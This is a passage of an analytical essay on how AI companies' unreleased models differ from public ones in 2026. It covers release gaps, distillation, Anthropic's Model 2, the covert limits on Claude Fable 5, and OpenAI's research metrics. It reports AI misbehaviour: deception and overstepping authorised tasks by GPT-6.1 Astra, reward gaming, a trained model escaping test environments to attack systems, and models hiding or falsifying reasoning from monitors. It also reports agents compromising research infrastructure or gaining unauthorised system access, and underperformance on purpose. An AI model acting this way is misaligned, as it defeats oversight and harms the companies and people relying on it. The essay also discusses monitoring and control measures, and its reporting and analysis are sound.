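| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2 November, sightings by Codex users | Unconfirmed | Possibly 2 November | 17 November | At least 15 days, if the sightings were real |

Three of the gaps are about six weeks long, but this is largely a coincidence because they measure different periods. The gap for Mythos Preview runs from staff use to a limited release, for GPT-5.6 from government previews to general release, and for Astra from training experiments to an announcement. Only one row, in effect, starts with a disclosed date of internal deployment, which is not enough to show a trend. The table also leaves out Google and later Anthropic models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

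Comparisons with earlier years are only slightly better. The 105 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 fall within the two to five months estimated for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, so Anthropic's gap shows no sign of having changed much. OpenAI's six or seven weeks looks short compared with the four months for o3, but the gaps are measured from such different starting points that the comparison is weak evidence.

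The reasons for delay changed more clearly. GPT-4 was also held back for safety work, but in 2026 hacking ability was the reason for the limited release of Mythos Preview, the controls on Fable 5 and the slowing of Astra. Hacking ability could keep delaying releases as models improve. But OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on general sale immediately, only eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra was announced, perhaps because it had already built most of the safeguards.

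## What are unreleased models used for when no release is planned?

Companies keep some models for internal use only, so the gap between internal access and public release never ends. These models bring in no sales, but they can speed up research for as long as staff find them useful. They can also help train other models that customers eventually buy.

### Why a company might keep a model

Many unreleased models are experiments that developers train to find out which data, methods and sizes work best. They never intend to sell most of them. Anthropic said in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that it regularly trains "exploratory" versions it does not intend to release. Occasionally one turns out well enough for staff to use.

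Cost is another possible reason. Suppose that answering a hard programming question costs $40 with a new model and $4 with the best one on sale. Most customers would choose the cheaper model, but a researcher whose experiment has been stuck for a day might spend the $40. Business customers seem to be careful about price. Fable 5 accounted for only about 11 per cent of spending on Anthropic's models, according to figures from the payments company Ramp cited in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

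A company might also train a model just for its own work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of the dangers from its models, acknowledges a strong incentive to use the models to replace both the technical skills and the judgement of its research staff, because such people are scarce (quoted in the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*). A model that excels at finding faults in Anthropic's training code could still be poor at helping a customer with a contract.

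Safety concerns can also keep a model internal, sometimes only temporarily. Anthropic at first considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release to the general public. By 28 May it was planning to sell models with comparable hacking ability within weeks because it had made "swift progress" on safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026).

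OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra failed at a later stage. OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026, having planned to release it in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

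It is unclear whether OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra. Cancelling a release does not in itself stop internal use, but a model that deceives people and oversteps its instructions is also risky to run on a company's own systems. Any head start from it was probably small, because GPT-6.2 Astra went on general sale about seven weeks later.

The remaining reason is competition. Rivals could use a released model in their own research and train their models on its answers.

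### How one model helps to build another

The most obvious use of an unreleased model is to do research work directly, such as coding and running experiments. The model helps only while staff keep using it, and it stops being a head start once customers can buy an equally good one.

Training data lasts longer. Staff can have the model write practice tasks and tests to check the answers. They can also have it attempt each task many times and keep only the attempts that pass, which are better than the model's usual output. For example, a model that solves a problem in one attempt out of 20 has about a 95 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 60 attempts. The next model can then learn from a correct solution that the old one rarely produces in a single attempt. The unnamed source who described OpenAI's use of an early o1 to produce training data may have meant something like this.

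In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). The simplest method is to train the student on the teacher's written answers. A company that runs both models can do more, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word before it chooses one. If the teacher gives 60 per cent to one word and 30 per cent to another, the student can learn both numbers, whereas the written answer reveals only the word chosen. The training reduces the quantity

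Σ *p*(*w*) log [*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)],

where *p*(*w*) is the teacher's probability for the word *w*, *q*(*w*) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible words. It reaches zero when the two models agree exactly. In practice the student usually remains somewhat worse than the teacher, but it costs much less to run. A company can therefore profit from a model that is too expensive to sell by selling its student.

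Anthropic's efforts to stop outsiders from training models on its models' answers suggest that even written answers are valuable. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's account of the company's report, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to get a real improvement on tests of coding, hacking or biology. Its defences include showing customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original, and having a small model paraphrase the remarks that the main model makes between steps of a task.

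Anthropic tested these defences by training base models on transcripts from its own products. The defences clearly reduced what those models learned about coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic can train on the original reasoning, which gives it an advantage over any rival that copies a released model. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get round them. Withholding a model is safer, since rivals then have no transcripts to collect.

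### Model 2

The best-documented model with no planned release is one Anthropic calls only Model 2. The company disclosed it on 14 August 2026 in the *Risk Report*, which covers the period up to 15 July. Anthropic wrote that it did not "currently have plans" to release the model. Axios reported that staff use it "heavily" for coding, agent work and data generation. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that researchers also use it to automate other engineering tasks.

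Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of its exploratory versions. It may well have begun that way, but its heavy use for everyday work also makes it an internal deployment. Anthropic had already reported the same uses for Mythos Preview in its April risk assessment of that model, which was then in limited release. The *Risk Report* also mentions a Model 1, which is about as capable as the Mythos models, but Anthropic does not expect to deploy it widely, even among its own staff.

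Anthropic first deployed Model 2 internally on a limited basis, in places with better controls, as the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The date of that deployment is not public, but the model was available inside the company by 15 July, 36 days after Fable 5 first went on sale. The capability gap that Fable 5 had narrowed therefore reopened, at least slightly, within about five weeks.

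Anthropic's *Risk Report* called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. It also described Model 2 as better than Mythos 5 in some areas, worse in others and "overall slightly more capable".

The larger lead is on CoBench, an internal test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. The model has to find the root cause of each of 449 real research and development problems that the company has already solved. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff completely would score at least 85 per cent.

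Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. It solved about 56 more problems than Mythos 5, a lead of 12.5 percentage points. If each model tried each problem once, the standard error of that difference is about 3.3 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to luck. But luck could easily explain why Mythos 5 scored slightly worse than the older Mythos Preview.

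The smaller lead comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number. Model 2 scored only about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz reads as roughly a month of progress. 吕 notes that the figure rests on limited data and has a wide margin of error.

The two results probably differ mainly because the index measures general ability, while CoBench measures one kind of work at one company. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic didn't bother to give Model 2 the full range of general skills, since it wanted the model for internal work. The two measures also gave different results for older models. Mythos 5 beat Mythos Preview by more than 1.5 points on the index but did no better on CoBench.

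Anthropic's choice of problems probably widened the lead as well. It left out those that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, so CoBench concentrates on problems where a better model can show an advantage. If Anthropic had added another 449 easy problems and every model had solved all of them, Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 would have been about six points.

CoBench is still the more relevant measure for estimating a head start in AI research. But it tests only part of a researcher's job, which is finding the cause of a problem that someone has already identified and solved. It does not show whether a model can choose a promising line of research. A higher score also does not translate directly into faster research. Anthropic judged in August that AI had not yet doubled its pace of progress, and reached the same conclusion for the later Claude Mythos 5.1.

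Mowshowitz also presumes that Model 2 is several releases ahead for internal purposes. He infers this from Anthropic's comparison with the jump to Mythos Preview, which was very large. But Anthropic said only that the new jump was smaller, and "slightly more capable" doesn't sound like several releases. Anthropic's description of Model 2 was fairly restrained even though the company had some reason to make its internal models look impressive. 吕 interprets the disclosure as a signal to investors that Anthropic was still at the frontier, ahead of a stock market listing expected in October.

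Model 2's lead may not have lasted long either. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after the report's cut-off date and has since introduced Mythos 5.1. Each of these models could have overtaken Model 2 for some kinds of work. The advantage a company gets from a model it never releases can last only a few weeks or months.

### Mathematics from unreleased models

Outsiders seldom see an unreleased model's work, but mathematics is an exception because they can check a proof without access to the model that found it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites both as public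 evidence of how powerful internal models have become.

These results show that the companies have models with extraordinary mathematical ability. They are weaker evidence of the capability gap between unreleased and released models, which depends on what the best released models could have done with the same effort. For the 2025 olympiad model, better prompts for the public models closed much of the apparent gap. A company can also use far more computing power on a famous problem than an ordinary customer would.

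Proving theorems is only indirectly linked to AI research. It differs from improving a training method, where researchers often have to wait for an experiment to learn whether an idea works. However, the same reasoning ability may help with both, and a checked proof is excellent training data because it is known to be correct. Publishing a proof lets everyone learn from it, but the company can keep the failed attempts and intermediate reasoning, which may be just as useful for training the next model.

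### The debate about ending public releases

Mills reported in Axios on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models "far more powerful" than those on sale, and that many employees no longer believed such models could be released safely. OpenAI's newest product, GPT-6.2 Astra, had gone on sale only a week earlier. If the report is right, a large capability gap remained between OpenAI's unreleased and released models even after that launch.

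Mills bases this on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the companies, some of whom have direct knowledge of the models. That is a lot of sources for a claim of this kind, but worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a journalist. The article gives no test scores for the unreleased models, so "far more powerful" could mean a lead of a few months or a much larger one.

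The main concern in the sources is control of these models. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat if cheating earns a higher score, and more capable models are better at finding ways to do it. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

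Some staff think the problems have a technical solution, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another option under discussion is to stop releasing future frontier models to the public and use them only inside the companies. Customers might still benefit through products for business, science or mathematics. But this would make the companies' head start in AI research permanent, because outside researchers would never be able to use the models freely in their own work.

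OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered the proposal more directly: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Its spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins during training and includes its own use of models, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. The models responsible for the attack on Hugging Face were unreleased, which supports Anthropic's point. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes that it has much stronger models than the ones it sells.

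## What can staff do with a model that outside users cannot?

Employees still have more access to a model than customers do after it goes on general sale. They can retrain it, connect it to the company's own code and computers, and use it without some of the filters that customers face. They probably also have bigger budgets and looser usage limits. Companies have documented some of these differences well and others hardly at all.

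### Budget, parallel agents, context length and speed

The best evidence on budgets comes from OpenAI, where the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices by mid-August 2026. At that rate, an outsider would pay about $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. A well-funded start-up might pay this for its best engineers, but few universities could pay it for their doctoral students. The same work presumably costs OpenAI less, since list prices normally include a profit margin.

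This figure measures how much researchers use, but not how much they are allowed to use. OpenAI doesn't say whether its researchers have a daily limit or have to wait for chips when customer demand is high. Their limits are very likely looser than an ordinary subscriber's, but may be only slightly looser than a large business customer's.

OpenAI also reports that a growing number of its researchers run four or more agents at once, counting helpers started by other agents. Customers can also run several agents at once if they can pay for them and stay within their usage limits, so the staff's advantage in running parallel agents is mostly a matter of budget.

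Context length is the amount of text a model can consider at once. With a longer context, a researcher could give the model more of a codebase or more records of past experiments. Long contexts are expensive to run, so a company could plausibly offer them to a few hundred researchers before it could afford to do so for millions of customers.

Staff could also get faster responses. A chip normally processes many requests at once, which makes each one cheaper but slower. A company could speed up its researchers' work by putting fewer requests on each chip, at a higher cost per request.

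There appear to be no public figures on whether staff get longer contexts or faster answers than outside users, so both benefits are only assumptions. OpenAI gives no such figures in its account of how its researchers use agents, and Kwon and Casper mention neither benefit in their comparison of internal and external deployment. The fast version of GPT-5.6 on Cerebras chips shows that a company can run a model at more than one speed, but OpenAI offered that version to selected customers.

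### Code, computing clusters and weights

Kwon and Casper list several permissions that a company can give an internal AI system but would not give an outside customer's chatbot. The system may read the company's private code, change experimental code, launch training runs and use other internal AI systems. Employees may also be able to change its standing instructions and behavioural guidelines. Kwon and Casper mostly assert these differences without measuring how common they are.

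Anthropic has confirmed some of these internal uses for its own models. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes the model's use in research, model training, security and safeguards, sometimes without frequent human involvement. The model worked extensively as an autonomous agent and could use computing resources, but it had no permission to manage access controls, so it was not supposed to give itself access to systems that staff had not opened to it.

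Customers can also connect a public model to code and computers, but only their own. This limits a university group, which has nothing like Anthropic's training code or clusters, much more than it limits Google, which has comparable resources. A company would have the advantage of its own code and clusters with anyone's model, but a better model is more useful to a company that has more of them for it to work with.

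The company also keeps the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. With the weights, researchers can train the model further, go back to an earlier version or study what happens inside it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February, Mythos Preview had started to game its rewards during reinforcement learning, so Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

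A later experiment shows more clearly what outsiders cannot do. Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real reinforcement learning environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. The resulting model strongly pursued high scores, and in simulations it tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much in the same simulations.

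An outside researcher could have tested the public models, but the training required Anthropic's weights and its 80 environments. Outsiders can run similar experiments on open-weight models, but the results may not hold for Claude.

Anthropic's researchers can also study the model's full reasoning. Customers see only a summary, and Anthropic now blocks requests that try to extract the original, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

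### Versions that refuse less

Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests, and they also run separate filters, called classifiers, that check the models' inputs and outputs. A *helpful-only* model is one that its developer has instead trained to comply with any request. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights as Claude Fable 5 but runs without some of the classifiers.

Kwon and Casper write that frontier companies often use unrestricted, "helpful-only" models internally for research and development because they are more valuable there. The documented uses are narrower. Anthropic used an early helpful-only version of Mythos 5 to test whether it could assist with biological and chemical weapons, since refusals would have hidden its capabilities. Even this version considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of dangerous biology tasks.

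Anthropic also lets some outside evaluators test helpful-only models, which have not been trained to avoid harmful answers. But these evaluators are selected partners with a specific job, and an ordinary safety researcher cannot buy the same access.

A helpful-only model probably helps little with most AI research, because models rarely refuse to debug training code or plot results. It is more useful for some safety research. For example, a team building a filter against harmful requests may need thousands of harmful answers as training examples, and a public model would refuse to write them.

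Working without the classifiers may help staff more from day to day. Anthropic reports extensive internal use of Mythos 5 before its release, including to investigate steering a model's behaviour and to improve a system for testing agents. Until June 2026, outside researchers could expect to do this kind of work with the best public Claude model too.

### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 with a new limit on AI development work. The launch post described the filters for hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation, but did not mention this limit, which appeared on page 13 of the 319-page system card.

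The rule covered requests "targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development" (original text quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's examples were building pretraining pipelines, setting up training across many machines and designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively and without notifying the user. By contrast, it would visibly hand blocked requests about hacking or biology to Claude Opus 4.8.

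Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reproduces Anthropic's list of three possible methods for applying the limits. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction as it answered, or use a version of the model with a small part retrained. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

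Even such a small share of traffic could have been a serious restriction for the few organisations involved. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1 per cent of organisations, and these used Claude as much as the average customer, the limits would have applied to 30 per cent of their requests. If they used it ten times as much as average, the limits would have applied to 3 per cent.

Anthropic gave two main reasons. It worried about speeding up AI development as a whole, and especially about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though it admitted it was uncertain how severe this risk was. It also pointed out that its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. A technical limit would also stop developers willing to ignore that ban.

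Commercial self-interest would have led to much the same rule. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* interprets the limits as a response to rivals, particularly in China, who might use Claude to build competing models. Mowshowitz suspected that the motives were a mix of competition and safety, and considered either a legitimate reason.

Anthropic evidently expected that rivals might use Fable 5. Its risk assessment covers the risk that the model might undermine research at other well-resourced AI developers, which could happen only if they used it.

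Anthropic did not publicly defend the secrecy in detail. One plausible reason for it is that people who can see a block can keep rewording their request until the block disappears. If the answer is only somewhat worse than usual, they may not realise they were blocked. Secrecy also let Anthropic hide false alarms.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models and had recently led such work at the research institute AI2, called the hidden limits "appalling" and "anti-science", according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). His work depends on the best available models, and he could no longer tell whether he was getting one. Other critics feared that academics couldn't measure Fable 5's abilities properly, because a poor result might come from the model's own weakness or from a hidden limit.

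Jeremy Howard, the head of the non-profit research group Fast AI, objected instead that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while weakening the same model for anyone else who tried to do the same. He considered this the opposite of the safe path because "the AI frontier advances, & power imbalance increases".

Howard was right that the limits did not slow Anthropic. They could still have slowed AI development overall by slowing other developers, which was one of Anthropic's stated aims. But that helps only if Anthropic is safe enough to be trusted with a larger lead. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the episode gave new support to people who suspected AI companies of using safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

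Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic changed course and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that software developers would receive a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman, and warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the filters. The company revised the system card on 11 June.

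The change ended the secrecy, but customers still had a weaker model for this work. Willison welcomed the change and said Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely. Lambert had a similar view on access, although the secrecy had reduced his trust in Anthropic more than an open restriction would have. He writes in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that he had expected Anthropic to restrict AI research eventually, and that he could now at least tell when Fable 5 was limiting him.

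Lambert is more concerned that science cannot advance inside a single company, because independent researchers have to test and evaluate new ideas. He proposes a programme that would give academics and non-profit researchers access without the safeguards, once the company had verified their identities.

The proposal shows a weakness in Anthropic's safety argument. If the concern is developers without adequate safeguards, Anthropic could exempt developers who have them, or whose research poses little danger. It already runs verification programmes for some cybersecurity and biology users, but its customer help pages describe no such programme for AI developers.

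### The rule that holds now

The limits now apply to Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Anthropic describes them as covering a "narrow set" of tasks, such as building infrastructure for training across many machines, designing AI chips, and writing kernels (small programs that control how a chip carries out a calculation) for certain non-standard chips. The help page no longer lists pretraining pipelines as an example, but the list may not be complete.

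When the filter flags a request, the customer sees a notice and gets an answer from Claude Opus 5. Users of the Claude apps can turn this switching off, and the conversation then stops until they edit the flagged request or choose another model. Developers have to set up the switching themselves, or flagged requests fail.

Anthropic has also extended the limits to a cheaper model, Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* states that Opus 5.5 has similar filters for AI development, which also fall back to Opus 5, a model with no such filters. Unless Anthropic changes this rule, customers will stay on Opus 5 for the restricted tasks even as it releases better models. A general release therefore no longer closes the capability gap between staff and customers on these tasks, and the gap will widen with each new model.

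The filters can interrupt other work. They check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a block even if the user's question would not. One commenter on Lambert's post reported that Fable 5 had flagged a question about an obscure 2012 paper on reinforcement learning. Anthropic charges customers for requests that the AI development filter blocks, even if the model has not started to answer. The company says charging for them is a way to disrupt coordinated attacks. It also says this filter has one of the lowest false positive rates of all its filters, but the help page gives no figure.

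The other filters probably interrupt more people. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* cites Anthropic's figure that more than 95 per cent of early Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. Since AI development requests did not fall back at launch, the remaining sessions had triggered filters for other subjects. AI researchers could easily have been among the users affected. On 10 June, Understanding AI's writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to the weaker model.

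### What restricts the staff

Employees face restrictions too, mostly on where a model may run and which systems it may access. Some restrictions apply before employees can use a model, such as the day of checks on Mythos Preview and the alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra.

Companies also monitor what their employees' agents do. By the end of August 2026, Anthropic had extended its monitoring to most forms of internal agent use. This monitoring reviews actions after the agent has taken them, so it can detect damage but not prevent it. Anthropic also runs the most autonomous agents either in an isolated environment or with a filter that can block their actions. An automated reviewer checks changes to infrastructure code before they take effect.

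Anthropic was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which implies that employees could still do so.

Only some employees can use the weights directly. In a security effort that began in April, Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold the weights. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Many employees therefore probably use the models through an interface, much as customers do, and only a smaller group can retrain them.

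On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training because it had discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with significant new restrictions. From 7 August, its researchers could run the model Astra only in higher-security environments, and some moved their work to other models.

Some restrictions interrupt training itself. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, after it began producing environments faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of those in use and reinstated the faulty ones only after fixing them. That summer it paused riskier environments for several weeks because Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside tests.

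Researchers can lose more time to these measures than to anything in a customer's terms of service. Some had to leave pretraining or reinforcement learning temporarily to work on security and safeguards. But the company decides when to lift such restrictions, and its researchers can argue their case to the people responsible. Customers have less influence, although in June Anthropic changed its policy in under two days in response to public anger.

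### Which differences matter most after release

The most important difference is probably that staff can train the model further, because outsiders cannot buy this access and developers use it to turn one model into the next. It also lets researchers test ideas about training directly on their best model. Outsiders can use a released model to write code for such an experiment, but they have to run the experiment on a weaker model.

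Budget is the next constraint for most academic and independent researchers. A released model can do the same programming for them as for an employee if they can pay for enough of it, but they also need chips to run the experiments it writes. The Rundown AI adds that smaller organisations would have to develop good ways of working with agents and find enough people to supervise them. Staff who had the model for months before release have had more time to do both.

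The limits on AI development affect far fewer people, and how much they matter depends on what else those people can use. A large rival such as OpenAI has its own weights, clusters and strong models, so it loses only whatever Claude does better. A small company that designs AI chips has no frontier model of its own, so it has to use Opus 5 or look for a competitor's model that will do the work.

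## What changes in researchers' work when they gain or lose a new model?

Two OpenAI reports show how work changed for the company's researchers during 2026, as they gained new models and, in August, partly lost one. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* came out on 6 September, three days after OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* followed on 18 November. Both mostly track how much staff use AI agents, which is easier to measure than how much useful research gets done.

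### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. To measure spending, it values the tokens (fragments of text) that a person's coding agents process in a day at the list price for outside developers. In mid-August, the median researcher's usage came to over $600 a day, and usage at the 90th percentile came to over $7,000.

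By October the median had reached $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day.

Agent-workdays measure running time instead of money. OpenAI adds up the hours that its researchers' agents run, including helpers that other agents start, and divides the total by eight. Before June, the research organisation used fewer agent-workdays than human workdays. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that in mid-August it used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. By October, the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher.

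The 5.7 figure measures how long agents run, not how much they accomplish, so it doesn't mean that each researcher had the equivalent of 5.7 extra colleagues. An agent that spends eight hours on a mistake counts as a full workday, while one that solves the same problem in ten minutes hardly counts at all. Heavy users also pull the average up. OpenAI reports that by June, the most active 1 per cent of its daily users across the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day.

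OpenAI tracks the number of experiments per person actively running them. This number rose through 2026, and in August it was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that the rise coincided with wider use of Codex, but also that the company had much more computing power than in 2025. The extra computing power could have let researchers run more experiments even without help from agents.

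The November figures make the link between agents and experiments look weaker. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, interprets OpenAI's charts as showing that experiments per researcher had nearly levelled out. Over roughly the same period, use of coding agents had grown about 900 per cent since July, and code written per contributor had also risen steeply. Researchers may have run short of chips for their experiments. They may also have run larger or better-chosen experiments, in which case a flat count could understate their progress.

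OpenAI also sorts the agents' output by type of work, using a scheme from Epoch AI that ranges from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share.

Colleagues used to do some of this work. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also declined, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel staffed by people.

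Success rates come closest to measuring useful work. OpenAI has an AI agent classify the tasks researchers delegate, groups them by how long a person would need, and leaves out those with an uncertain outcome. Between March and October, the share that agents completed without anyone stepping in rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

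In the six months before the September report, researchers intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI nevertheless announced in that report that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On these figures, the intern could do such tasks some of the time, often with guidance.

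The rise in success rates doesn't show how much the models improved, because researchers also changed what they delegated. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but only 25 per cent of complex tasks in writing inference code, which runs finished models. If researchers delegated only these two tasks, and the share of checks rose from a fifth to three-fifths, the overall success rate would rise from about 36 to 57 per cent with the same model. Monitoring is one of the categories that grew, so some of the observed rise may have come from the change in tasks.

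### Did Astra cause the summer jump in spending?

Willison noticed that the median researcher's spending accelerated sharply in late July, and his "best guess" was that employees had just gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, ordinary researchers had the model for five or six weeks before its announcement on 3 September.

The table shows the spending figures alongside other events. The March figure comes from the investor Tunguz (2026), the June and July figures from Willison's description of OpenAI's chart, and the later figures from OpenAI's two reports.

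| Time in 2026 | Median spending per day | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | $14 | |
| June | About $150 | GPT-5.6 in internal testing |
| Early to mid-July | $150 to $165 | GPT-5.6 on general sale from 9 July |
| Late July to early August | Rising steeply | Training service shut down on 20 July, price cuts on 30 July, restrictions on Astra from 7 August |
| Mid-August | Over $600 | Much of the work on Astra on hold |
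| October | $2,400 | Astra already on sale |

Several things support Willison's guess. A version of Astra existed by 20 July, just before the jump. Spending had been flat for weeks before the jump, so a sudden cause seems more likely than a gradual change of habits. A new model had also increased usage before, when OpenAI's researchers were testing GPT-5.6.

However, large increases were common that year. Median spending grew more than tenfold between late March and June, probably before most researchers could have had Astra. It also grew about fourfold between mid-August and October, mostly after Astra's announcement. The summer jump was similar in size to this later one, but faster.

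Price could explain much of the jump even if Willison is right. In early September, Astra cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output, according to Adi (2026), in *OpenAI API pricing in 2026*. The corresponding prices for GPT-5.6 Sol were $4 and $20, so Astra was 2.5 times as expensive. A researcher who used $160 of Sol a day and moved everything to Astra would have reached $400 without using a single extra token. Getting to $600 would have taken only 50 per cent more tokens. (This assumes that OpenAI valued the use of unreleased Astra at the price it later charged customers.)

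The agents' running time suggests that price was not the only factor. Running time rose from less than one agent-workday per human workday before June to 3.1 in mid-August, and list prices don't affect that measure. But the two published figures are at least ten weeks apart, so we can't tell from them whether running time also jumped in late July.

The price cuts on 30 July probably did not cause the rise directly. They applied to the two cheaper GPT-5.6 models, and OpenAI cut the price of the smallest, Luna, by 80 per cent. Researchers would have had to use Luna more than five times as much for the dollar value of that use to rise. The cuts may still be related to the rise, because OpenAI made them after improving the efficiency of the systems that run the models, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The same improvements could have freed chips for staff.

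The security measures may also have freed chips. After OpenAI shut down its training service on 20 July, the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply. Some of the idle chips could have run coding agents instead, and the timing is consistent with this. But OpenAI hasn't reported such a transfer, and chips set up for training may be hard to switch to other work at short notice.

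Spending may also have risen because of new tools, without any change of model. Researchers were increasingly running several agents at once, and a tool that makes this easier can increase their spending. Faster service could also increase it. OpenAI sells a Fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol that is up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price, so the same tokens would cost twice as much for a researcher who switched to it. We don't know how many staff used this mode or whether OpenAI counted it at the higher price.

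The restrictions on Astra are the hardest fact to reconcile with Willison's guess that Astra drove the rise in spending. A few dozen people with early access could not have raised the median from $160 to $600, because at least half the research organisation had to be spending at least $600. Astra would therefore have had to be widely available by mid-August, but the 7 August restrictions had confined it to higher-security environments. If Willison's guess were right, one would expect spending to dip or at least level off after that date, but he describes it as continuing to climb.

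Both could be true. Researchers may have been able to use Astra as a coding assistant inside the secure environments while other work with it stopped. The restrictions could even have increased the use of agents, because teams had to rebuild their workflows and agents are good at fixing infrastructure.

Astra probably contributed to the jump, partly because of its price, but the evidence is too weak to show when OpenAI deployed it internally. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing its researchers' weekly token use for each model.

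### The August restrictions as a natural experiment

The August restrictions come close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one condition and researchers compare what happened before and after. A security concern suddenly made Astra harder to use, and OpenAI tracked how teams divided their chips between Astra-class models and others in a set of reinforcement learning workloads.

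In the week after 7 August, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, on top of the effects of the July measures. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall, so the total hardly changed.

A smaller percentage could offset most of a larger one because the other models had more chips to begin with. If *A* is the initial allocation to Astra-class models and *O* the allocation to the others, then

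0.172 × *O* ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*,

which makes *O* about 2.9 times *A*. Astra-class models therefore had roughly a quarter of the chips in these workloads before the restrictions and about a tenth in the following week. The total fell by only about 2 per cent.

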